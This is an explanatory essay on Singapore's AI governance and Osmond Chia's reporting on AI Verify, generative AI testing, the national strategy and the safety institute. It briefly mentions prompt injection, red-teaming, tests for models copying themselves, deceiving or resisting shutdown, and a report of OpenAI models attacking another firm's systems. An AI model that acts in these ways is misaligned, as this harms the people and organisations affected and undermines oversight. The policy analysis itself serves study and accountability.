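# Osmond Chia's reporting on Singapore's AI governance

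## Osmond Chia and Singapore's AI testing scheme up to mid-2023

Osmond Chia is a journalist who covered technology for The Straits Times, Singapore's main English-language daily, and later moved to BBC News. At The Straits Times, Chia reported on how Singapore governs artificial intelligence (AI). The government has relied mostly on published guidance and free testing tools instead of a general AI law. Most of this work comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's media and technology industries. In June 2023, Chia covered the launch of a foundation to develop AI Verify, IMDA's voluntary framework and software toolkit for testing AI systems.

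Chia's BBC work covers a wider range of subjects. A journalist directory's page, *Osmond Chia* (2026), lists BBC stories from June to August 2026 about the life sentence of the founder of Evergrande, the collapsed Chinese property company; US tariffs on a material used to make chips; and the first Chipotle restaurant in Mexico. Many of the others are about AI companies, including one about OpenAI models that attacked the systems of another firm, Hugging Face.

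SPH Media Trust, a company which has no shareholders and is not state-owned, publishes The Straits Times. According to State Media Monitor's *SPH Media Trust (SMT)* (2026), the government committed up to S$900 million to the company over five years to 2027, and the company also has commercial income, of which it publishes no current breakdown. MCI (2023) told Parliament that the government money is earmarked for technology, talent and vernacular-language media. The ministry that provides it is also IMDA's parent ministry. Chan Yeng Kit, SPH Media's chief executive since July 2024, chaired IMDA until March of that year. State Media Monitor found no evidence that officials direct what the newsrooms publish, but it also found no law or charter that would stop them. The newspaper is therefore a good source for what the government announced, but a weaker one for whether a policy works.

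### From written guidance to a toolkit

Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019 and a second edition in January 2020. The framework was voluntary guidance for companies, based on the principles that AI-assisted decision-making should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI should serve people's interests. It covered responsibility within the company, the human role in decisions, the handling of data and models, and communication with customers and others.

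To decide how much to involve people, for instance, a company was to estimate how likely a wrong decision was to hurt someone, and how badly. If the harm was likely and severe, a person should make the decision and the AI system should only recommend. If it was unlikely and slight, the company could let the system decide alone. For cases in between, a person would supervise the system and could step in. The 2020 edition kept this structure and came with a self-assessment guide and a collection of examples from companies.

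An obvious weakness of this kind of guidance is that outsiders have little evidence for judging a company's claim that it follows the framework. In 2022, IMDA piloted AI Verify, which was also voluntary, to give companies a common way to test their systems and results to show afterwards.

### How the original toolkit works

AI Verify covers eleven principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth together with social and environmental well-being. It assesses a system against them through process checks, which are questions the company answers, and technical tests, which the software runs on the model.

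A company begins by designing the report it wants. The AI Verify Foundation's user guide describes a canvas where the user places components page by page, such as a bar chart of fairness results or a pie chart of how far the system meets the safety criteria. These choices determine which tests and checks the company must complete. A company that wants its report to match the AI Verify framework can use a template, which fixes the layout and tests in advance. A company that designs its own report can leave out a test it expects to go badly, which matters to anyone who receives the report.

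The process checks work like a questionnaire. They list steps the company should have taken under each principle, such as assessing the system's risks. The company says whether it took them and cites its documents as evidence. The software cannot confirm the answers. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) allows either the company or an independent party to do the assessment, so an outside assessor may examine the evidence, but the scheme does not require one.

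For the technical tests, the company saves its trained model as a file and uploads it with a set of test data. The toolkit treats the model as a black box, feeding in data and measuring the output without examining the model's inner workings. The original toolkit had technical tests only for fairness, explainability and robustness. For the other eight principles, including safety and security, reports rely on the process checks.

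Fairness tests compare how often the model is right or wrong about different groups of people. Robustness tests alter the data, for example by degrading an image, and measure how much worse the model performs. Explainability tests estimate how much each piece of input contributed to the result. One common method is SHAP, which the AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* lists for a later version of the toolkit. SHAP compares the model's predictions with and without a given input, over many combinations of the other inputs, and averages the differences. For a model that scores loan applicants, it might show how much a high income raised someone's score and how much a short employment history lowered it.

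According to the AI Verify Foundation's primer, the toolkit could handle only supervised learning models, which learn from examples with known answers, and only those that sort cases into categories or predict a number. The primer excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The foundation's FAQ narrows the range further to some two-category and number-predicting models built with any of four common software libraries, with a limit of 4 gigabytes each for the model file and the test data.

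A report also does not mean that IMDA has approved the system, or prove that the system is safe, unbiased or lawful. The primer describes the toolkit as a way to verify a company's claims about performance, and adds that it does not define ethical standards, "i.e. no pass or fail". The law firm Bird & Bird notes that companies can share their reports with stakeholders to demonstrate transparency. This is useful because a bank's customers or business partners would otherwise see no test results.

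### A loan model as an example

In an invented example, a bank tests a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The test data contain 100 creditworthy applicants from group A and 100 from group B. The model approves 60 from group A and 45 from group B, so the approval rates are 0.60 and 0.45. The gap is 0.15 and the ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, which means a creditworthy applicant from group B is three quarters as likely to be approved as one from group A.

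The AI Verify Foundation's *Fairness Metrics Toolbox for Classification* includes "false negative rate parity", which compares how often the model wrongly rejects people in each group. Here those rates are 0.40 for group A and 0.55 for group B. The gap is still 0.15, but the ratio is now 0.55 / 0.40, or about 1.38, so the same decisions can appear in a report as "three quarters of the chance of approval" or as "38% more wrongful rejections". Either way, the toolkit would show the difference, and the bank could chart it.

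Another measure might show no difference between the groups. Suppose the data also contain 100 applicants from each group who are not creditworthy, and the model approves 20 of them in group A and 15 in group B. Group A then has 80 approvals in total and group B has 60, and a quarter of the approvals in each group are mistakes. A bank that cares about bad loans could truthfully say that its approvals are equally reliable in the two groups, even though the model is more likely to turn away creditworthy applicants from group B.

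The AI Verify Foundation's guide calls this the "Fairness Metrics Selection Problem" and offers a decision tree for choosing a measure. The tree is useful because it encourages a company to think about which kind of error matters most in its business. But the bank still chooses the measure, and it also decides whether a gap of 0.15 is acceptable, because AI Verify sets no threshold.

### The Foundation's launch and the problem of generative AI

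IMDA announced the AI Verify Foundation on 7 June 2023, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann's *Ensuring the Responsible Use of AI* (2023). The Foundation is a non-profit body that develops the toolkit as open-source software, so outside programmers can inspect the code and add tests. It names seven premier members: IMDA, Aicadium, IBM, Microsoft, Google, Red Hat and Salesforce. Aicadium is an AI company backed by Temasek, Singapore's state-owned investment firm. The other five are American technology companies that sell AI products or the software that runs them. The companies bring in engineers who know how such systems fail, but they also help shape the tests for products they sell.

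Chia reported the launch the next day in *Google, Microsoft and other tech giants form alliance with IMDA* (2023). At least 60 companies had joined, Chia wrote, including Meta, Adobe and the Singaporean bank DBS, and IBM and Dell had shown interest in the 2022 pilot. Josephine Teo, the Minister for Communications and Information, told the conference that a desire for AI safety "need not mean pulling the drawbridge to innovation and adoption", which fairly sums up why Singapore preferred a voluntary toolkit.

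Much of the article concerned generative AI, which had reached the general public with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. IMDA and Aicadium had published a discussion paper on its risks, and Chia covered all six: mistakes, bias, misuse by criminals, copyright, toxic content and privacy. The paper reported bias in image generators, which typically produced someone with light skin when prompted for an "American person" and people with ragged clothes and primitive tools when prompted for an "African worker". As an example of a mistake, it cited a sexual harassment scandal that ChatGPT had invented about a law professor. In the official release, which also appears as Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023), IMDA called its approach to governing generative AI "practical and accretive", meaning that it adds measures step by step.

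The article did not mention that the toolkit could not test generative AI, which was the most important fact about it for anyone worried about the six risks. Readers told that the Foundation had "set its sights on generative AI" and that its toolkit was now open to all companies could easily have concluded that a company might run a chatbot through it. The primer of the same month ruled that out. Two smaller points were also imprecise. Chia described the toolkit as analysing "AI code", although it tests a finished model from the outside, and attributed the principles to the Foundation, although IMDA had drawn them up earlier. None of this is unusual in a news story written within a day of a launch.

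The limitation follows from how the newer systems work. Chatbots run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what is likely to come next. A tester can compare a loan model's answers with the correct ones because only two answers are possible, but a language model can answer the same question in countless ways, some true, some partly true and some fluent but nonsensical. Even a fairly small language model, with 7 billion adjustable numbers stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, well over the toolkit's limit. Many companies also use models that they can reach only over the internet and could not upload.

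In *Ever looked yourself up on a chatbot?* (2024), Chia described asking Meta AI, a chatbot built on the language model Llama 3, who Osmond Chia was. It produced a detailed and entirely false biography of a photographer jailed for sexual assault after a prolonged trial on 34 charges, an error that comparing approval rates would not catch. The chatbot cited Chia's own byline page at The Straits Times, and Chia guessed that it had confused the reporter with the headlines, possibly from court cases Chia had covered.

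Testers of language models mostly use two other methods, benchmarks and red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring and comparing models. It is easy to repeat, but it covers only what its makers thought to ask, and a model may score well because the questions were in its training data. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system produce harmful or wrong output. They can find failures that no benchmark covers, but the result depends on their skill, languages and patience, and finding no problems does not prove that there are none.

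In June 2023 there was little agreement on how to use either method before a product's release. Chia reported that Elham Tabassi of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology told the conference that one immediate need was guidance on how to verify and validate such models. IMDA took up that work in October 2023 with its evaluation sandbox, a joint programme with companies to work out how to test generative AI.

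## Late 2023: the evaluation sandbox and National AI Strategy 2.0

IMDA announced the evaluation sandbox on 31 October 2023. The next day, The Straits Times published Chia's report, *Experimental platform to ensure AI models developed in Singapore suit local context* (Chia, 2023), which focused on culture. Chia explained that developers typically train generative AI on data from the open internet, which may not adequately represent Singapore's mix of racial groups and languages. Mah (2023), in *IMDA, AI Verify Foundation Launch Gen AI Evaluation Sandbox*, quoted an IMDA spokesman telling The Straits Times that models might also miss the variety of faiths and languages within each racial group. A Singaporean of Indian descent may be Hindu, Muslim, Christian or Sikh, and may speak Tamil, Punjabi or mostly English at home, so a chatbot that assumes one combination will be wrong about many people.

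The model developers in the sandbox were foreign companies, although the headline referred to models developed in Singapore. Marketing-Interactive's *IMDA launches experimental AI platform to reveal cultural gaps in current landscape* lists Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, IBM, NVIDIA, Stability AI and Amazon Web Services. The companies building applications on such models included the Singaporean bank OCBC and the telecoms company Singtel. Deloitte, EY, TÜV SÜD and Resaro joined as outside testers.

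Ideally, each case would involve a model developer, a company using the model and an outside tester, along with regulators such as the privacy commission. Until then, model developers had most of the skill in testing these systems. A developer knows the model, but a bank has a better idea of what its customers will ask, and may care about mistakes that a general test would miss.

IMDA also planned to work with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, on red-teaming for Singapore's languages and cultures. Anthropic would provide its models and research tools. This would give IMDA expertise it would have struggled to build alone, but a developer would also help design tests for products like its own. A Claude model was later among the four in IMDA's regional red-teaming challenge, according to its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*.

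### The catalogue of tests

Participants were to share a draft catalogue of existing tests, AI Verify Foundation's *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations* (2023), in which LLM stands for large language model. The Foundation sorted the tests into five categories:

- General capabilities, such as reasoning, summarising and factual knowledge.
- Knowledge of a particular field, with tests for law, medicine and finance.
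- Safety and trustworthiness, including bias, toxic language and leaks of private data.
- Extreme risks, such as a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks or copy itself to other computers. The Foundation recommended these tests only for the most advanced models.
- Undesirable uses, such as producing disinformation. The Foundation made no systematic search for these tests and listed those it came across.

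A formula can mark a test answer by comparing it with a reference text, but this works badly for open-ended questions. People judge those better, but they tire and tend to give middling scores. The Foundation cited research in which marking with another language model was 22 times cheaper and 129 times faster than using people. However, these models have their own biases and may give higher scores to long answers, answers in a certain position on a list, or answers they generated. The Foundation therefore recommended combining methods.

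It also proposed a baseline of tests for every language model before release, whatever its purpose. It chose the tests by starting from the principles of AI Verify, whose toolkit could not yet test these models. It dropped explainability because it is hard to work out why a large model gave a particular answer, and reproducibility because someone using a model for creative writing may not want the same output every time. It also dropped human oversight and security because they depend mainly on how a company runs the system. Robustness, fairness and data governance remained, and the Foundation turned these into five things to test: robustness, factuality, bias, toxicity and data governance.

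For factuality, one suggestion was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. For toxicity, a tester could use RealToxicityPrompts, which supplies the beginnings of sentences for the model to complete, and score the results with software. The data governance test checks whether a model reproduces personal information from the emails of Enron, the collapsed American energy company. It works only if the model was trained on those emails, which the Foundation had to assume because developers rarely disclose their training data.

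The baseline did little to address the problem Chia had described. One of its bias tests uses American census data and another uses tweets in African American English. A third, GlobalOpinionQA, compares a model's answers with survey answers from different countries, but country averages cannot show whether the model accounts for differences between communities within Singapore. The Foundation acknowledged that the usual framing of toxicity and bias was "Western-centric" and that most available datasets were in English. It advised companies to use tests suited to their own users where these existed, and generic ones otherwise.

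The Foundation also found no existing tests for deception, long-term planning, help with dangerous science or resistance to being shut down. It wrote that there were no agreed methods for evaluating language models, so two testers could reach different results for the same model. It warned that its recommendations "should not be taken as an endorsement of the reliability and validity" of the tests, which it had chosen for being comprehensive, easy to use and scalable.

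Chia's description of the sandbox as containing "standardised evaluation tests" is too generous, because the companies were still working out what a standard test should be. But Chia was right to lead with culture, because IMDA could add something there that the large American developers were unlikely to produce on their own.

### The national strategy

Five weeks later, on 4 December 2023, Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister, launched National AI Strategy 2.0. It replaced a strategy from 2019 that had centred on national projects in areas such as education and healthcare. *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (Government of Singapore, 2023) sets out fifteen actions under ten "enablers", grouped into three "systems".

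| System | Enablers | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Activity drivers | Industry, government, research | 1–4: company AI centres, start-ups, public services, research plans |
| People and communities | Talent, capabilities, placemaking | 5–9: top researchers, more AI practitioners, business adoption, worker training, a site for the AI community |
| Infrastructure and environment | Compute, data, trusted environment, leader in thought and action | 10–15: computing power, privacy technology, government data, regulation, security, international partnerships |

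Most of this is economic policy. Governance comes in the last three actions.

Under Action 13, which concerns regulation, the government undertook to update the Model AI Governance Framework and AI Verify for new risks, including those of generative AI, and to clarify the responsibilities of everyone from model developers to users. It would also turn guidelines into technical standards and build up a domestic industry to test and certify AI. The measures it wanted to pilot included watermarking, which marks AI-made content so that it can be recognised, and model cards, which describe a model's purpose and performance. Requirements would depend on the use, so a company using AI to improve a video game would face less scrutiny than one using it to select job candidates. A common platform would help regulators of different sectors coordinate. On legislation, the government promised only to "consider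 updates to broader standards and laws".

Wong (2023) explained the caution in *Launch of Singapore's Second National AI Strategy*. Wong said that governments had largely left social media alone and everyone was now suffering the consequences, but that strict rules for AI would also be a mistake because nobody could yet predict how people would use it. Wong's example was a licence that developers could get only by proving that their system would cause no harm, which would probably stifle innovation. Such a licence is easy to reject, and it is stricter than what the European Union chose when it reached political agreement on its AI Act later that week. The EU decided to make developers of high-risk systems assess and manage the risks, without asking them to prove that there were none.

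Under action 14, on security, the government would first give advice and guidelines to organisations that run AI systems, and later work with companies on security standards and joint red-teaming.

Action 15 was to make Singapore an "ambitious and pragmatic international partner". The government said the United States and China dominated the field, but a small country could have influence by offering practical tools and working with many partners. Wong mentioned work with the US to make the two countries' governance frameworks compatible, research planned with the UK's new AI Safety Institute, and a forthcoming guide to AI governance for Southeast Asia. Singapore would also help train officials from the 108 members of the Forum of Small States, which it convenes.

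### The target of 15,000 practitioners

The government gave a number for only one of the fifteen actions, which was to raise the pool of AI practitioners to 15,000. A Straits Times list of the actions, republished by the government's Economic Development Board, put the existing pool at about 4,500. Wong described practitioners as data and machine-learning scientists and engineers, and distinguished them from "creators", who do cutting-edge work, and from ordinary users.

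Chia wrote about this target in The Straits Times on 6 December. The report opened with experts saying that Singapore could reach 15,000 quickly, partly because of university courses and retraining. Chia named five people, four from Singapore's universities and one from the local laboratory of the software company SAP. All five worked for institutions that train or employ such workers.

Only two of the five addressed whether the target was attainable. Soo Yuen Jien of the National University of Singapore (NUS) thought it was realistic in the short term, since the university's computing school had more than 4,000 students and many of its courses touched on AI. Boh Wai Fong of Nanyang Technological University called the target "not impossible", which is more guarded than Chia's opening. A rough calculation would have helped the article. If those 4,000 students graduate over about four years,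 the school produces roughly 1,000 graduates a year. Even if all of them became AI practitioners in Singapore, the school alone would need more than ten years to supply the additional 10,500.

In the article, Ben Leong, also of NUS, expected most of the new workers to build applications on existing models such as ChatGPT, which takes less technical skill than developing a model. If such people count as practitioners, the target becomes much easier to reach but means less. Another NUS computing academic, Kan Min Yen, was more direct in HR Asia's *Tripling Singapore's AI workforce to 15,000 not just about numbers*, saying that specific talents and ideas mattered more than the total because one exceptional person could start a whole new sector.

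Chia's article covered none of the governance actions, so anyone who read only this article would have thought the strategy was a plan for recruitment. The omission is reasonable in a follow-up story about jobs, especially as The Straits Times had listed all fifteen actions elsewhere.

### The deadline and later progress

Chia also wrote, correctly, that the government had not said when it meant to reach 15,000. In *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2 to uplift Singapore's social and economic potential* (2023), from what is now the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), "three to five years" refers to the strategy's ambitions as a whole. Neither Wong's speech nor action 6, which contains the target, gives a date for the target. Other outlets, including HRD in *Country launches updated National AI Strategy*, gave three to five years as the period for tripling the workforce.

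Tan (2025), a senior minister of state, later gave a timeframe for the target itself. In *Opening Keynote by SMS Tan Kiat How at ATxEnterprise 2025*, he spoke of reaching 15,000 "over five years". He did not say when the five years began, but if they run from the launch, they end in December 2028.

The latest official count is from the same event in May 2025, when IMDA said Singapore had more than 6,000 AI professionals, according to EDB's *Singapore doubles down on AI with 800 new training spaces* (2025). If "professionals" means the same as "practitioners", Singapore had added about 1,500 in eighteen months, or 1,000 a year. To reach 15,000 by the end of 2028, it would have to add roughly 2,600 a year from then on. The figure of 214,000 in IMDA's *How Upskilling Talent Powers AI Transformation* (2026) is for the whole tech workforce in 2024.

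The training schemes are small by comparison. IMDA's *Industry Leaders to Accelerate Tech Adoption including GenAI* (2025) lists the 800 places announced in May 2025 as 400 roles at companies such as Microsoft and Singtel, 300 apprenticeships over two years, and 100 places on an advanced course over three years. The advanced course is for existing practitioners, so it does not increase their number. MDDI (2026) told Parliament that the government's main apprenticeship programme, which it had promised to expand under action 6, had trained just over 400 people since 2018. Most of the increase will therefore have to come from universities, companies' own training and recruitment abroad, which Leong had already described as difficult because of rising costs.

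The government revised the strategy on 20 May 2026. MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026) lists ten new priorities, one for each enabler, and national "missions" to bring AI into manufacturing, finance, healthcare and transport links. A National AI Council chaired by Prime Minister Wong had been directing the work since February. The full text keeps the target of 15,000 over five years and reports "good momentum", but its chapter on talent gives no new count.

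That chapter puts more emphasis on "AI bilingual" workers, who know their own profession well and know enough about AI to use it in their work. The government plans to train 100,000 of them over three years, starting with accountants and lawyers. GovInsider's *More early adopters of AI needed in Singapore* reported that Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, has likewise said that Singapore needs many more workers proficient in AI than it had envisaged. In August 2026, Teo announced almost 2,000 more job and training opportunities. Xinhua's *Singapore curates 2,000 AI job, training opportunities* (2026) reported that these also cover cybersecurity and software engineering, so only some of them will count towards the 15,000.

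## 2024: the framework for generative AI and the national safety institute

Six weeks after launching the strategy, the government published a draft of its promised update to the governance framework. Goh (2024) covered the draft for The Straits Times in *S'pore proposes new governance framework for generative AI*. Josephine Teo told the newspaper at the World Economic Forum in Davos that, in a field this new, "somebody has to offer something, put it on the table" before the international discussion could advance. Heng Swee Keat, then deputy prime minister, launched the final version on 30 May 2024. Zhaki Abdullah covered the launch for The Straits Times, and The Nation (Thailand) also ran his report, as *S’pore launches new governance framework for generative AI* (2024). According to Abdullah, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation had consulted some 70 organisations, including Microsoft, Google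 and the US Department of Commerce.

Chia wrote neither report, but three of Chia's articles from that year cover problems the framework was meant to address: a chatbot's false claims, the security of company chatbots, and Singapore's position between the United States and China.

### The nine dimensions

AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* extends the guidance of 2019 and 2020 to generative AI. It has nine parts, or "dimensions":

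- Accountability: how the companies behind an AI product share responsibility for it.
- Data: the quality of training data, and the use of personal and copyright material.
- Trusted development and deployment: safety measures, and telling users about them.
- Incident reporting: what to do when a system fails.
- Testing and assurance: checks by outside testers.
- Security: protecting models from attack.
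- Content provenance: ways to show that AI made or altered something.
- Safety and alignment research: work on making models follow human intentions and values.
- AI for the public good: access, public services, training for workers and energy use.

Some of these parts mostly describe a dispute. On copyright, the Foundation notes that owners want payment and a right to opt out, while others argue that training a model does not copy creative expression. It recommends "open dialogue". Those it thanks for comments include representatives of film studios, record companies, OpenAI, Google and Meta, so agreement on anything firmer was unlikely. On personal data, the Foundation asked policymakers to explain how existing law applies to generative AI. Singapore's privacy commission did so in July 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Rahmat Lim's *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal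 Data in Generative AI* (2026).

The part on provenance covers the technology's limits more openly. Reading a watermark hidden in an AI-made image usually requires tools from the company that put it there, and people can remove other records of an image's origin. Someone might even use such labels to make a fake look genuine.

### Who is responsible for a chatbot's mistakes

A language model usually reaches its users through several companies. For example, a bank might build a customer chatbot on an American company's model and run it on a third company's servers. If the chatbot quotes the wrong interest rate, the cause could be the model's training, an outdated document from the bank, or the bank's decision to let a chatbot quote rates at all.

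The AI Verify Foundation proposes dividing responsibility in advance according to how much each party controls. The idea comes from cloud computing, where the provider secures the infrastructure and the customer secures its own applications. In the example, the developer would be responsible for how it trained and tested the model, and the bank for the documents it supplied and any filters on questions and answers.

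The division of responsibility also depends on the type of model. If the bank can use the model only through the developer's service, the bank has little control. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the bank can run and alter the model itself, so it is responsible for more. It should then download the model from a reputable source, to avoid a copy that someone has tampered with.

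The bank decides whether to offer the chatbot, however, and it may know very little about the training data. The Foundation wants model developers to lead in working out the division because they know their products best. This makes sense technically, but it also lets the party with the most bargaining power draft the terms. According to a footnote, the details "will need to be worked out gradually".

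The framework offers mostly ideas for further study on harm that has already happened, and nothing it describes gives an injured person a claim. Some developers, including Microsoft and OpenAI, had begun to cover their customers against certain risks, such as copyright claims. The Foundation suggests that governments could make it easier for victims to prove damage and consider no-fault insurance, which pays out regardless of who was to blame.

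Chia had written about this problem ten days before the launch, in the first-person article about Meta AI's false biography. Besides inventing the conviction, the chatbot claimed that 11 victims had testified and that many people had hailed the verdict as a victory for the #MeToo movement. Chia wrote that, more than a year after ChatGPT reached the public, chatbots "have not stopped lying". Chia was right that the problem persisted, and the example shows how serious a single error can be. But "lying" is a loose word for software that assembles plausible sentences, and one search is little evidence of how often such errors happen.

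Dividing responsibility would have been easy in this case, because Meta both developed the model and ran the chatbot. Chia's options for redress were less clear. The obvious one was a defamation claim, but that generally requires someone else to have seen the statement, and Chia had asked the question alone.

### Reporting incidents

For flaws that have not yet hurt anyone, the Foundation borrows a practice from software security. A researcher who finds a weakness reports it privately to the maker, which typically has 90 days to fix it before publishing the details and crediting the researcher. AI developers could set up similar ways to report flaws. This would work well for a trick that makes a chatbot reveal customer data, but less well for invented biographies, because a developer can block one false answer without fixing the tendency to produce others.

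Under the framework, a company should have a process for reporting and fixing incidents. Depending on how serious the incident is and how far AI was involved, this could include telling the public and the government. The framework does not define a "severe" incident, name an authority to receive reports or set a deadline. For comparison, it cites the EU's AI Act, which gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. Serious incidents under the Act include deaths, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. A chatbot's false answer about a journalist would probably not fall under this rule, because a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system.

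In October, new guidelines from the Cyber Security Agency gave companies more practical advice on preparing for incidents. Chia (2024), in *Beware of rogue chatbots that introduce security risks*, reported that the guidelines urged companies to test their AI systems often, especially chatbots that serve the public or connect to confidential data. One danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that manipulates a chatbot into revealing information from the systems behind it. The agency also wanted companies to plan for failures, from a malfunctioning chatbot to the disruption of critical infrastructure, and to give users a way to flag concerns.

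Chia was careful to write that the agency "urged" and "advised", and noted that the guidelines did not cover the use of AI in cyberattacks and disinformation. Chia mentioned no duty to report incidents to a regulator, so the gap in the framework remained.

### Outside testers and Project Moonshot

AI Verify lets a company assess itself. Under testing and assurance, the AI Verify Foundation wants independent testers to give a second opinion, as auditors do in finance. These testers would at first use the same benchmarks as the developers. Later, international standards bodies could agree on common methods, and an accreditation scheme could establish which testers are competent and independent.

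An outsider who repeats a developer's tests can catch misreported results, but will miss any dangers that the tests don't detect. The Foundation says that benchmarks and red-teaming "still fall far short" of a robust assessment. Accreditation has also taken time. In May 2026, Josephine Teo was still describing work on accrediting organisations to evaluate AI products, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore in talks with tech firms about adding ‘nutrition labels’* (2026).

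On 31 May 2024, the day after the framework's launch, IMDA and the Foundation released Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit for testing applications built on language models. The original AI Verify toolkit could not test these applications. Abdullah (2024) explained in *S’pore rolls out new toolkit to test gen AI safety* that a company connects its application to the toolkit and chooses from ready-made criteria. The benchmarks can check, for instance, whether the application understands local languages and cultural contexts. Attack modules are used for red-teaming, which means trying to provoke the application into inappropriate or violent output. The Government Technology Agency contributed a tool that recognises vulgar terms in Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English. The Foundation also agreed to develop a common safety benchmark with MLCommons, an AI industry organisation. Companies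 could now test a chatbot before offering it to customers, but they still chose the tests, as they did with AI Verify.

### The Digital Trust Centre

The job of improving the tests went largely to an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The government launched it on 1 June 2022, according to IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022). It researches "trust technologies", such as ways to analyse sensitive data without exposing it and to judge whether an AI system is reliable. Its S$50 million grant from IMDA and the National Research Foundation began on 1 October 2022. Part of the centre's task was to train 100 researchers.

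On 22 May 2024, IMDA designated the centre as Singapore's AI safety institute, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). Other countries have similar institutes, usually publicly funded, to give governments technical advice on AI risks. The S$50 million grant predates the designation and also supports privacy research, help for companies and other work outside AI safety, so it is not the institute's budget.

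Digital Trust Centre's *About us* gives the institute four areas of work:

- Testing and evaluation of AI models.
- Safe design, development and deployment of models.
- Content assurance, which deals with the risks of AI-made content.
- Governance and policy.

The safety institute's research includes using language models to attack other language models, which could make red-teaming faster. It also includes watermarks that would help trace harmful content to whoever made it.

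IMDA is the lead government agency for the Singapore AI Safety Institute. According to the institute's *About Us* page, IMDA develops baseline policy and represents the institute abroad, while the centre leads technical work with IMDA's help. The institute designs tests, studies effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots, and has since carried out joint tests with its foreign counterparts. It does not describe any power to make a company hand over a model, correct a fault or delay a release. In practice, it can test a model only if the company cooperates or if it can obtain the model without the company's help.

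In the 2024 framework, IMDA describes economic development, regulation and social inclusion as its "three concurrent hats". An agency that wants AI companies to invest in Singapore has a reason to cooperate with them rather than compel them, but combining these roles also gives it closer contact with the engineers whose products it needs to understand.

### Partners abroad

The institute's first major agreement after its designation was with the UK. Josephine Teo and Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, signed a memorandum of cooperation in London on 6 November 2024. MDDI's *New Singapore UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024) lists four areas: research on safer systems, international standards, information exchange between the two institutes, and joint development of safety tests. It also mentions intellectual property arrangements, which matter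 if the institutes share tools. The announcement contains no budget, timetable or named joint project. Yeo (2024) covered the agreement for The Straits Times in *S'pore, UK sign pact to boost AI safety, reliability*.

Singapore also wanted to keep working with both the United States and China. In *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*, Thian reported that Josephine Teo spoke in London about discussions with both countries and the many others Singapore could work with. One result was a guide to AI policy for small states, which IMDA wrote with Rwanda's technology ministry.

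A month earlier, Chia (2024) had covered this balancing act in *Singapore aims to be a trusted, neutral hub for collaboration*. At a conference held by The Business Times, which SPH Media also publishes, then education minister Chan Chun Sing said Singapore would choose technology for its usefulness, wherever it came from. He had challenged the Singapore University of Technology and Design to have American and Chinese models "working side by side", and considered less sensitive uses, such as design, a suitable place to start. He also disliked the conference's theme, "The Next Arms Race", because it implied that one country could gain only if another lost.

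Chia reported these as the minister's opinions and asked the university for a response. Its president, Phoon Kok Kwang, said it was open to AI from various countries and already worked with Meta and China's Alibaba, so the minister's challenge was not entirely hypothetical. Chia also noted that the conference's organisers had worked with the Chinese technology company Huawei, which is relevant to the question of neutrality.

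Chia quoted the minister, the university president, a manager at OCBC and a director at AI Singapore, the national AI programme, and none of them doubted that Singapore could stay neutral. But Manoj Harjani did the following year, in *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He expected it to become harder to stay open to both countries' technology as each closed itself off from the other. A university can run two chatbots side by side fairly easily, but a country would find it much harder to do the same with chips or data centres if one of the two governments objected.

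### Safety labels

The framework's section on trusted development calls for something like food labels for AI. Developers would disclose the data used, the computing infrastructure for training, test results, safety measures, known risks, intended uses and how they handle users' data. On 15 July 2024, Teo (2024), in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at the Personal Data Protection Week*, announced that IMDA would consult companies on guidelines to put this into practice.

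Teo said that telling users how a model works and what its limits are would be like including a leaflet in a box of medicine. Testing the model before release for problems such as invented facts, toxic language and bias would, in Teo's comparison, be like testing a household appliance, which then carries a label showing that it was tested. Teo also asked what a developer would have to test to get the label, and left the question for the consultation.

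The comparisons make the proposal sound stricter than it was. Medicine leaflets and appliance safety marks are usually required by law and backed by an authority that can take a product off the market. Teo said only that the guidelines would "recommend" transparency. A leaflet can still help people who read it, and a standard format would make products easier to compare. Two years later, the government introduced an information card for chatbots, which is also voluntary, according to The Star's *AI chatbot providers urged to display ‘info cards’* (2026).

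### The argument over voluntary rules

The nine dimensions of the 2024 framework are not legally binding, but companies must still obey laws that apply with or without AI. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025) lists laws on safety, intellectual property, personal data and competition, and adds that a company may have to pay for harm under the ordinary rules of contract and negligence. The AI Verify Foundation calls the framework "the first step" and promises more detailed guidelines.

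Critics object that only careful companies will follow voluntary rules. In *Counter AI chatbot abuse by mandating user feedback channels, transparency* (Koh, 2026), academics in Singapore called for legal duties on chatbot operators after reports of sexual imagery and of chatbots affirming users' suicidal thoughts. They wanted operators to let users report harmful answers and to publish annual reports on how their chatbots handle subjects such as self-harm. Carol Soon of NUS pointed to a Californian law that requires such reports and lets people sue companies that break it.

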